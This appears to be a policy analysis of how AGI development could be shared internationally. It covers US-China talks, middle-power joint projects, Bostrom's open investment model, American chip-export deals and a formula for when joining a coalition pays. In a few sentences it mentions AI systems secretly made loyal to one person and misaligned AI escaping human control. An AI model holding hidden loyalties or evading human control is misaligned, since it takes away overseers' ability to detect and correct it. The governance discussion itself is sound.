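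Concessions are a bigger problem for MAGIC than for a simple ban. Members that build an AGI together have to agree on how it behaves, including what it tells citizens about their own government and whether police can use it for surveillance. Parties to a ban only have to agree on the limits and the inspections. Even so, the draft agreement states that it would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though probably less than the current path.

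MacAskill thinks that having several democracies share control would help protect against dictatorship, and China would add nothing to that protection. But China and the United States would each have strong reasons to stop the other from seizing control. Including authoritarian states could make it harder for one country to rule the rest, while doing little for people whose own governments already oppress them.

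### How far the United States and China have got

Any universal project would need the United States and China to agree. When Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump at the White House in September 2026, their governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

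The two governments described the dialogue differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), and used it in naming the talks. China's foreign ministry called them an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The American side also presented the November talks as the first, but China's commerce ministry said the first had taken place during trade negotiations in September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

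US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. Yeni Şafak reported that he wanted future talks to consider AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. On 10 November he said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

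Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, over Chinese objections.

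Whether the November exchange took place is unconfirmed. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming. The Shenzhen summit fell within the deadline but was separate from the dialogue, which Bessent leads with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng.

None of the commitments reported so far would limit a training run, open a data centre to inspectors or give either country access to the other's models. The dialogue is therefore weak evidence that MAGIC is feasible. It suggests that the two governments can discuss shared dangers while competing, and an incident channel would require little of either. Trump's position is unclear. He said that he and Xi both want AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA quotes him opposing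 "any form of globalist regulation".

### What supporters would accept instead

Supporters of a universal project have several fallback options. Hausenloy and colleagues would consider replacing the single facility with a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This might speed up safety research but would make secrets harder to protect. They also suggest that the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development could begin with national moratoriums and then build a treaty on them. The draft agreement also comes with a plan to reach the full halt in stages.

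Ryan accepts coordination among democracies as a first step. He wants the UN General Assembly to start a process on inspecting frontier AI before the next major leap in capability, and he wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set the standards. A US-led coalition could meet his demands gradually by opening its rules to others. It would struggle more to satisfy supporters of the draft agreement, who accept only a halt and would object to a project that sped up training to gain a lead, however many countries it admitted.

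## The case for middle powers building together first

Neither a US-led project nor a universal one can start unless Washington agrees. Middle powers are states that have real assets in AI, chips, capital or talent but cannot match the United States or China alone. They could wait years for an offer and then get only a low tier of access, so some writers advise them to build together first. Together they might build a frontier model of their own, or come close enough to bargain for a better tier. Interest in the idea grew after June 2026, when the US government temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models.

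An ally with a share in a working model would have a much better outside option than it has now. It could refuse a poor offer and hold out for stronger terms, such as the founders' veto missing from Forethought's draft treaty.

### The Oxford blueprint

In November 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" build a shared model. These are countries that have researchers, data and computers but not enough of them to sustain frontier development alone. The paper doesn't name the members. Most of its examples are European, though its 29 authors include researchers in Canada and South Korea and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government.

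They think these countries otherwise have to choose between dependency and weakness. A country that relies on American or Chinese models risks data theft, worse terms of trade and loss of service, while one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. Sharing a model offers an alternative because training it costs the same however many countries use it. A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Members would train the model together, and each would then run as much inference as it needed.

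Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost about $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. A developer trying to stay at the frontier also pays for staff, experiments and failed attempts. The projections extend past trends, and the blueprint's notes include a much higher forecast from Dario Amodei, who expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, compared with $1.15 billion on the trend.

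Computing power is the group's weakest asset. By the blueprint's count, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The plan therefore relies on computing capacity that Europe was about to build, including five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027.

That timetable has already slipped. The European Commission did not open its tender for the gigafactories until 30 July 2026, and the first may not operate until about mid-2028, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). If costs follow the blueprint's trend, a leading training run will cost 2.4 times as much in 2028 as in 2027, so even a one-year delay is expensive. The plan also assumes that American companies will keep selling the chips, so Washington could stop the project by blocking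 chip sales, without restricting anyone's access to a model.

Abecassis and colleagues are more confident about talent. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. But the 87 include people who moved to American companies years ago and people from countries that might never join. Citations are also a poor guide to who can train a very large model.

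The partnership would have a few central facilities rather than one per member, so that enough researchers work in the same place. Governments would oversee it, but appointed leaders would run it. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and would probably receive licences to the models, either on equal terms or in proportion to what they put in. The founders could instead decide to run the models centrally or release the weights. Companies in member countries would get cheap, guaranteed access to the models and could build products on them. Other countries could take part at lower levels, for instance as research partners.

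The blueprint has no voting formula and no total budget, so a government can't yet work out what its contribution would buy. It also sets no limit on training outside the partnership, so members would keep the right that a tiered AGI coalition would ask them to give up.

Abecassis and colleagues expect the partnership to produce models "at or near the frontier", but do not estimate how many months behind the frontier those models might be. They note that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France built models comparable to the leading ones for less money, and they hope that research into new methods will reduce the need for computing power. They also argue that a failed attempt would still leave behind data centres, datasets and trained staff. But they accept that only a competitive model would spare members the choice between dependency and weakness. Without an estimate of the lag, a government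 cannot tell whether it would be paying for independence or for a useful research programme.

### An Airbus or a club

Two other proposals are looser. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) announced one of them, a policy brief by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle, published two months before the Oxford plan. The brief calls for an international laboratory modelled on Airbus, with public and private backing, open infrastructure and democratic values.

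The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, wants the EU to start a club of AI middle powers. ECFR's *Capability club*, written before India's AI summit in February 2026, suggests joint research into cheaper routes to frontier AI. The EU would also let other members use its gigafactories if they paid a reasonable amount and gave it access to their own computing facilities. Members might later help poorer countries adopt AI.

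| | Abecassis and colleagues | Public AI | ECFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Bridge powers, not named | A laboratory for "the rest of the world", with Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea as examples | The EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea |
| Cost | $6.6 billion for a leading run and $20.6 billion for a leading cluster in 2028; no total | No figure in the announcement | No figure for the club; the EU's €20 billion for gigafactories is the starting point |
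| Access to results | Probably licences, shared equally or by contribution | AI as a public good; no terms in the announcement | Use of one another's computing; no rule for sharing models |

The club would be the easiest to set up, because each member keeps its own machines and trades time on them. But building a model takes more than computing time, and members would still have to agree on who trains it and who may use it. Under the Airbus proposal, if "open" means that anyone can download the results, a country could get the same model as the members without joining or paying.

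ECFR would leave regulation until later because it thinks most middle powers care more about innovation, citing the light-touch approaches of Japan and India. This probably makes the club more attractive. But when members negotiate over a larger coalition, they could have more computing power and still no common position on the training limits they would be asked to accept.

### The price of a serious attempt

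Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates in *The Moonshot* that the whole undertaking would cost about $500 billion over four years. He says he is no expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers might be off by a lot, but he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

| Item in Leicht's estimate | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and secure data centres for them | 275–300 |
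| Payments to limit political opposition, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for the equity they give up | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies, their teams and their data | 25 |
| Rented chips and government supercomputers until the new sites open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents to write code | 3 |

These items total $486 billion to $511 billion. The chips and data centres alone would cost about fourteen times as much as the blueprint's leading cluster for 2028. Much of the difference comes from scope, because Leicht prices four years of an entire laboratory, including the experiments between large training runs. If he is roughly right, the half-million chips planned for Europe's gigafactories would be about a sixth of what the project needs.

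The $500 billion comes to $125 billion a year if spread evenly over four years. Brookings reports that five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. Leicht thinks the project could manage with less because it wouldn't initially have billions of users to serve. He expects it to produce a basic model, a few months behind the frontier, soon after its first clusters open. He thinks it might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch.

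He thinks a realistic coalition would be smaller than ECFR's. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join when they are ready. He doubts those three would be reliable members today, given their ties to the United States and their need for its protection. But leaving out South Korea, which makes much of the world's advanced memory chips, would weaken the group's bargaining position and its finances.

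A middle-power project would also have tiers of its own, since other countries could pay for guaranteed access one level below the members', without full voting rights. A country too poor to invest in the project might prefer its terms to those offered by the United States, but would still be using a model that other governments controlled.

Leicht does not expect any of this to happen. He thinks cautious governments will not stake their finances on a speculative technology, and that access deals with the United States are the best option for now. He presents the project as what a country would have to do if frontier AI proved decisive and American supply unreliable.

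### Defection and American pressure

Even if governments found the money, they would have to stay together while the United States offered them reasons to leave. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, discusses a "third stack" of AI models and hardware independent of the American and Chinese ones. It would be viable only if many countries agreed on common standards for buying and using AI. The memo warns of serious collective action problems. Each country gains if the others pay for an alternative, but can do even better by accepting a private deal from Washington. Washington has a reason to offer such deals.

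Leicht doubts, for example, that Britain would refuse an American offer of large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. To prevent defections, he would have members irreversibly commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, and would limit how soon they could sell their shares. This would help with the compliance condition but make the participation condition harder to meet, since governments would risk a great deal before anyone knew whether the project worked.

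The United States has already begun pressing its partners to stay out of competing AI initiatives. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that told recipients they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, but the draft does not name China, and Brookings thinks the wording is broad enough to cover a project among America's own allies. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. According to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, the department said publicly in October that trusted partners in Pax Silica could not also engage substantively in initiatives with "a competing vision for super intelligence".

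Middle powers could also pressure Washington. If the United States blocked chip sales to the joint project, Leicht proposes that its members withhold lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips. He hopes Nvidia, which needs these supplies, would then lobby the US government to let the sales continue.

Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* makes the bargaining case more directly. It suggests small alliances, such as one between India, France and Japan, that pool talent, research budgets and computing. If Washington threatened to restrict models or chips, the alliance could win better terms by threatening to switch to open-weight models or other chip designs. The threat would work only if those alternatives were good enough to use, so members would still have to build something.

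Building and bargaining also depend on the same leverage. The Stanford memo warns that a country may be able to use a supply-chain threat only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers. A group that threatened to withhold lithography machines to get chips for its own project might have no leverage left to demand a better tier in an American project. Leicht acknowledges this tradeoff and calls the project an all-in bet.

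Middle powers could also use access to their markets as leverage for safety. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr that middle powers admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept testing before release and independent audits. Middle powers could do this without building a joint model, but it would not guarantee them access to anyone else's, since a company could respond by keeping its best system out of those markets.

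### Settling for choice

Brookings recommends a smaller goal. It argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across every layer of AI, and should instead try to keep enough capacity and bargaining power to avoid becoming subordinate to the countries they depend on. They would still share some large training runs and computing facilities, but would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways, telecommunications and factories, where customers care about who operates a system and under which country's laws. They would use foreign open-weight models where those could do the job safely.

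Under the middle-power proposal, countries and companies that supplied money, technology, energy, data or customers would receive corresponding rights to the shared facilities and intellectual property. Major decisions would need a supermajority, so that no single member could dominate the group or block its decisions. Members could continue with national projects and American or Chinese partnerships as long as they did not divert shared assets or undermine the group's security. They would therefore give up much less than members of a tiered AGI coalition, but they would also receive less if AGI arrived soon.

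Brookings would begin with Japan's Noetra project, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations and is developing models for robots and other machines. Its planned cluster would use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it too depends on American supply. Brookings expects a broader effort to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but acknowledges that the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. It hopes to narrow the gap through public purchasing, since EU authorities alone buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. But most of that money already pays for other things, and only the part spent on AI could support the effort.

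Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, which would keep the market competitive without trying to build the best one. Leicht thinks such a model would not protect anyone if Washington restricted the best models and they were far ahead, which is the case that worries him most. If Washington didn't restrict them, he argues, countries could buy them instead.

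The two proposals address different fears. A model slightly behind the frontier could stop American companies from charging very high prices, because customers could switch to it. It would be much less helpful to a country that needed the best available system to defend itself against cyberattacks.

### When a joint model would pay

Which of these fears is justified depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, October 2026) distinguishes four scenarios by the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. The scenarios are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

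If frontier models are only slightly more capable than models countries can download or buy cheaply, a joint frontier model is hard to justify, however quickly it is built. Countries can instead spend the money on putting the available models to use.

A large gap makes it much more valuable for the group to have its own model, but whether the group can build one in time depends on the speed of progress. If progress is slow, computing sites that open in 2028 could still produce a competitive model. The case for building together is strongest when the gap is large and progress is slow, provided that members can keep buying chips.

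Chokepoint World combines a large gap with fast progress. The United States would have both the means and the motive to restrict its best models, so a country would have the most to gain from having its own. But catching up would get harder each month, and the United States would have more reason to block the country's chip supply. Leicht designed his project for roughly this situation, and it would be a gamble even at the scale he describes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that some middle powers might do better to secure a position in the supply chain that they can use to protect their access. They think such leverage would be valuable in almost every scenario.

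Governments would have to commit money before knowing which of these scenarios they were in. This favours investments that are useful in several of them, such as data centres and research staff, over a $500 billion project that is useful mainly in one.

### What these governments have done together

So far, middle powers have cooperated mostly by issuing statements. In September 2026 Norway and Finland led a group of 20 countries and the EU in calling for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that the signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not Britain, and describes the statement as "just a call to action". In October Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it.

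The September signatories held a follow-up meeting in October. A further call came from Paris in November, and EU ministers issued statements on 1 December. None of these texts commits signatories to give up developing frontier models or grants them access to one.

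## The case for sharing access without a joint project

Some writers would leave building AGI to companies. Other countries would buy shares to get a stake in it, and would buy models and chips to get the technology, often under deals between their governments and Washington. This option needs less change than any form of joint project because share ownership and bilateral deals already exist, so nobody would have to set up a new organisation or wait for a treaty.

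### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He takes no position on whether one company would be better than several, though his main example is a single American firm, "AGI Corp".

AGI Corp would sell shares to the public and to sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states. Any one country, including America's rivals, could perhaps buy up to 20% of the shares. All shareholders would receive profits, but some shares would carry more votes. In Bostrom's example, there are three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the other two classes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

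Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration, and he wants votes spread widely, but such classes also make it easy to concentrate them. If the founders held 1% of the company in thousand-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. A country that owned 20% of the company would have less than 2%.

Investors would also need to trust that the US government wouldn't seize the company once it became enormously valuable. Bostrom wants American leaders to promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could keep some intellectual property in foreign holding companies and some data centres abroad, so that a US seizure would not capture everything. Influential shareholders would also have reasons to oppose a seizure.

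Foreign governments could also hold keys that keep the company's American data centres running. Suppose nine countries each send the data centres a signed message at regular intervals, and the machines stop unless at least four messages arrive each time. At least six countries would then have to withhold their messages to shut the machines down.

The company would need stronger internal oversight than an ordinary large firm. Its board might meet more often and have its own resources for checking on managers. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit humanity would own a significant part of the company. It could also be a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives directors more room to put a public mission ahead of profit. Bostrom thinks foreign governments could then sue in American courts if the company neglected that mission.

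The US government would set safety standards and could block a product or halt development until the company met them. Because AI may advance faster than officials can write rules, Bostrom suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials working inside the company or, at the extreme, a public-private partnership. If the government wanted only one AGI company, it could also subsidise AGI Corp, let it buy its competitors and restrict their access to chips.

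In June 2025 Bostrom thought the existing industry was already close to this model, because anyone could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, and large investors from friendly countries could probably negotiate stakes in private developers such as OpenAI. Much of his case is therefore an argument against nationalising these companies.

### What a shareholder gives up

Under open investment, a country's stake depends mainly on what it pays, whereas its access in a tiered coalition depends largely on what it promises. A country could own a fifth of AGI Corp and still train frontier models of its own. The participation condition is therefore easy to meet, and there is hardly any compliance condition, because a shareholder has no training limit to break.

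Share ownership does little to restrain anyone. Bostrom accepts that it would not currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own programmes, though he thinks it might make those programmes somewhat smaller or less urgent.

The voting classes could reintroduce tiers, with votes as the reward. A country that rejected the responsible AI framework might be limited to one-vote shares. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that Washington could use the right to buy thousand-vote shares to persuade other countries to copy its export controls.

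Bostrom also argues that open investment is fairer than a national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, and 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally and nobody else owns.

AGI Corp would compare less favourably with a broader joint project. Forethought's US-led plan reserves a tenth of its equity for countries in good standing, while a poor country would get no AGI Corp shares unless it could pay for them or a charity bought them for it. Bostrom's estimate also assumes that influence follows share ownership, and shares carrying a thousand votes each would make influence much more unequal.

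### Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom compares open investment with three kinds of government project: a national one like the Manhattan Project, a jointly run laboratory like CERN, and an investment partnership like Intelsat.

| Model | Owner | Bostrom's main objections | Advantages he accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The US government | Excludes 95.8% of the world's people; needs huge public funding; could concentrate power in the security services | Can develop AI very quickly |
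| CERN | Member governments | Needs huge public funding; slow to set up; an international staff makes secrets hard to keep | Fairer between countries; may be more acceptable to great powers |
| Intelsat | Member governments, roughly in proportion to what they invest | Needs a treaty and public money; has no private owners to defend it | May seem more legitimate; may spare members American tax |

Intelsat is the closest of the three to his own model. Forethought's plan for an AGI version would sell shares to companies and individuals, which partly addresses his objection about private owners. The tax advantage could matter a great deal to a foreign government, because the United States would collect most of the tax on AGI Corp's profits and a country with 10% of the shares would receive 10% of what was left.

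None of these projects would stop competitors by itself. Bostrom argues that if having only one AGI project were desirable, the United States could give a company a monopoly with much the same tools it would use for a government project, including licensing laws and pressure on the chip supply chain.

### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they call a rough research note, concludes that the answer is very unclear. Their best guess is that merging Western AGI development into one project would do more harm than good. However, Forethought's later plan for a US-led project argues for a monopoly.

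A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, since regulation might restrain them anyway. Competition can also encourage companies to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

A merger could ease or intensify the race with China. Combining Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for instance by blockading Taiwan. More bureaucracy and less innovation could also shrink the lead. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically harder, even with a longer lead. That political difficulty is a problem for Forethought's later plan, in which the main benefit of a monopoly is that it could pause.

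A single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and more government help. But it would also be a more valuable target, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several companies do now. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a merger to improve security more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

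Their main objection to a single project is that it could concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise to notice if a rival has secretly made its AI loyal to one person, and a reason to expose it. A single project would face less outside scrutiny. It could also keep its best models for itself, whereas competing companies have to sell good models to attract customers. The project's rules could include checks and a duty to sell access, but its leaders might ignore them once they had enough power.

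Giving allies votes, as Forethought's US-led plan does, would add some independent governments but would not bring back the competitors. The objection also applies to Bostrom's single-company version. AGI Corp's shareholders could vote against its managers, but few could detect a hidden loyalty in a model. Hadshar and Davidson's argument therefore better supports open investment in several companies.

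They also propose ways to stop one company from getting too far ahead. Governments could make the leader sell cheap API access to models close to its best. They could also make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). This would spread access without a joint project, but with the weights of powerful models in more places, more people could steal them.

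### The American AI Exports Program

A country that wants the technology more than the profits can buy it from American companies. In July 2025 Trump ordered a government programme to promote such sales, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, as Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* recounts. The government now calls it the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

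Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies offer packages that include chips and servers, data systems, models, security and applications for fields such as healthcare. The Commerce Department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of its hardware by value comes from the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. The department approved 33 groups in November 2026. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that the sellers will get faster export reviews and referrals for federal financing. Approval doesn't guarantee a sale, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*.

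The programme's published terms mostly concern sellers. Buyers' obligations come from export rules and bilateral deals. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) describes one such deal, in which the United States agreed to allow the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the rest can go to American companies for data centres they run in Qatar. The deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

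None of the announced conditions limits what Qatar may train. Even if QAI's chips were only as powerful as H100s and ran at half speed, 100,000 of them could reach Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. Qatar could therefore get enough chips for a training run that the US-led plan would forbid without special permission.

Washington cares more about China getting access to the chips. Its November rule on remote access requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that rents computing equivalent to at least about 750 H100s to companies based in China or certain other countries. A foreign data centre that takes on such a customer after the chips are delivered must also get American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower status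 in the export control system, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

These terms can change without a partner's agreement. The rule also introduced licence requirements, with some exemptions, for chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Both countries had already signed the Pax Silica declaration when the bureau released the rule. Earlier partnerships offer little more certainty. Many of the agreements Washington made with partner countries in 2025 were not legally binding, according to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*.

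Buyers may also become dependent on American suppliers. CyberScoop reported that the order behind the programme aims to have American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends easing buyers' worries about sovereignty with data centres in their own countries and hardware that protects data during processing. These measures would help keep their data private, but Washington could still withhold the next model.

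*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme for economic statecraft, not just to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If it only approves such deals, partner countries will get little they couldn't already buy.

### Ownership without control

Shares give a foreign government a claim on profits and perhaps some votes, but no custody of the model. Bostrom replies that the government could seize any data centres on its territory as a last resort, or use its key to help shut down the American ones. Neither option gives it very secure control, because a seized data centre might not hold the best model, and an American government determined to take over the company might copy the weights to machines without the shutdown system.

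The US government could also override shareholders without seizing their property. Bostrom's protections mainly guard against seizure, and he accepts that the government might restrict sales of the best models for security reasons. When the government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, a foreign investor could have kept its shares and still lost access to the models.

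Bostrom replies that foreigners would have even less influence over a nationalised project or a privately held company. This is a good argument against a purely American project, but a weaker one against a coalition whose members had vetoes or held parts of the encrypted weights. He doubts that governments could agree on such a coalition in time.

He also hopes that wealthy and powerful shareholders would defend the company. But he warns that AGI companies could be easier political targets than arms manufacturers, because they would employ few people and voters might blame them for job losses.

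The US government has become more willing to own parts of strategic companies. Between the start of 2025 and the end of July 2026, it announced 43 such deals worth $29.9 billion, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA va deveni acționar în patru companii private*. In one, it agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. Buying a minority stake is very different from expropriation, and Bostrom lists it among the ways a government could help an AGI company. Still, foreign investors in such a company might find that its regulator also owned part of it.

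### When a joint project would be better

Bostrom thinks the case for a joint project would be stronger if it were important to have only one AGI project in the world, and if China and other powers would close their own programmes for an intergovernmental body but not for an American company. In 2025 he thought such an agreement was a remote prospect. He adds that if it became possible, rivals might also agree to close their programmes for an American company, especially one too far ahead to compete with.

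Hadshar and Davidson would look more favourably on a single project if governments could not protect several companies from theft, or if regulation failed to stop those companies from racing. They would also reconsider if China could not speed up in response, or if someone designed a project that reliably shared access and prevented a coup. A higher risk of AI escaping human control could also change their minds. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, but acknowledge that many others think it is higher.

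They also suggest a more limited joint project that would only train models and test their safety. It would have to share near-frontier models with several companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. A tiered coalition could combine this with Belfield's idea of licensed companies in each member state, so that countries shared the cost of training without one organisation controlling every use.

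## Whether access is worth giving up independent development

Whether a country should give up frontier training in exchange for access that others control depends on how much the access adds to what the country could get anyway, and on how likely the access is to last.

### What each kind of benefit costs the giver

A coalition can offer only what its leading members are willing to share. In their 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis and colleagues describe three motives for sharing AI. Some people want to speed up growth in poorer countries and protect workers whose jobs AI takes over. Others want those countries to be able to build and regulate technology themselves. Powerful states may also share AI to win partners, markets and support for safety rules.

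A tiered coalition mainly serves the geopolitical motive, because it offers access in exchange for restraint. It can work directly against self-determination, because its central demand is that members not develop competing models. Dennis and colleagues give such a restriction as an example of a condition that could keep a recipient from building its own capabilities.

Dennis and colleagues divide the benefits into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. Resources include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. These are the most useful benefits for a country that wants its own AI industry, but also the riskiest to share, because the chips that run a hospital's software can also train a rival model. They cite theoretical models of competition in which sharing technology makes a race more likely. A country that is far behind may not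 bother to compete unless it receives enough help to have a chance of winning.

Sharing resources can also slow the leading developers, who need the same scarce chips. The recipient may get little from the chips if it lacks the engineers to use them. Only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were reportedly still there in 2022.

Giving countries access to finished systems spares them the cost of development and lets the supplier keep the weights. The supplier must still pay for the computing and accept some risk of misuse. For the poorest countries, the price would have to be far below what rich customers pay. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least 20% of average income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet, so a cheaper subscription would not have helped them.

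Money is the most flexible benefit because governments can spend it on anything. It doesn't directly give the recipient a dangerous capability, though it can pay for chips. The main obstacle is political. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Dennis and colleagues think companies would be more likely to keep this promise if it were legally binding from the start.

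The giver's costs therefore push it towards hosted access, which it can meter and withdraw.

### When joining pays

The participation condition can be written as a formula. Suppose frontier access is worth A a year to a country, its outside option is worth O, and the obligations of membership cost C. The access lasts with probability p. If the supplier withdraws it without warning, the country is left with something worth L. Joining pays if:

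pA + (1 − p)L − C ≥ O

Solving for p gives the lowest certainty at which the country should join:

p ≥ (O + C − L) / (A − L)

In this illustration, frontier access is worth 100 a year, open-weight models are worth 80, and a member that loses access without warning is left with 60. Membership obligations subtract 10 either way. Joining is better than staying out only if the chance of keeping access is above 75%. At 90%, membership is worth 90 + 6 − 10 = 86, compared with 80 outside. At 70%, it is worth 70 + 18 − 10 = 78, so the country should stay out.

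A member that loses access ends up with less than a country that never joined, because it has built its public services around the frontier model and let its own research teams break up. It can still download open-weight models, but needs time and staff to switch to them. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Minimum certainty of access |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
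| Open-weight models are worth 70 | 50% |
| Open-weight models are worth 85 | 87.5% |
| Open-weight models are worth 90 | 100% |
| Obligations cost 5 | 62.5% |
| A member that loses access is left with 70 | 67% |
| Obligations end when access ends | 67% |

The quality of open-weight models has a large effect. If their value rises from 80 to 90, even a perfectly reliable supplier can only match the outside option. The last two rows suggest that a supplier could improve its offer without sharing a better model. It could promise a long notice period, help members keep a backup system running, or release them from the training limit if it cuts them off.

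The formula covers a single year, but the risk of losing access accumulates. Suppose a member faces a 10% chance each year of losing access permanently, and remains bound by its obligations afterwards. Its chance of having access falls from 90% in the first year to 73% in the third, which is below the break-even point. Over five years, membership would be worth about 397, compared with 400 for staying out. A government should therefore want firmer guarantees for a treaty that lasts for decades than for an annual contract.

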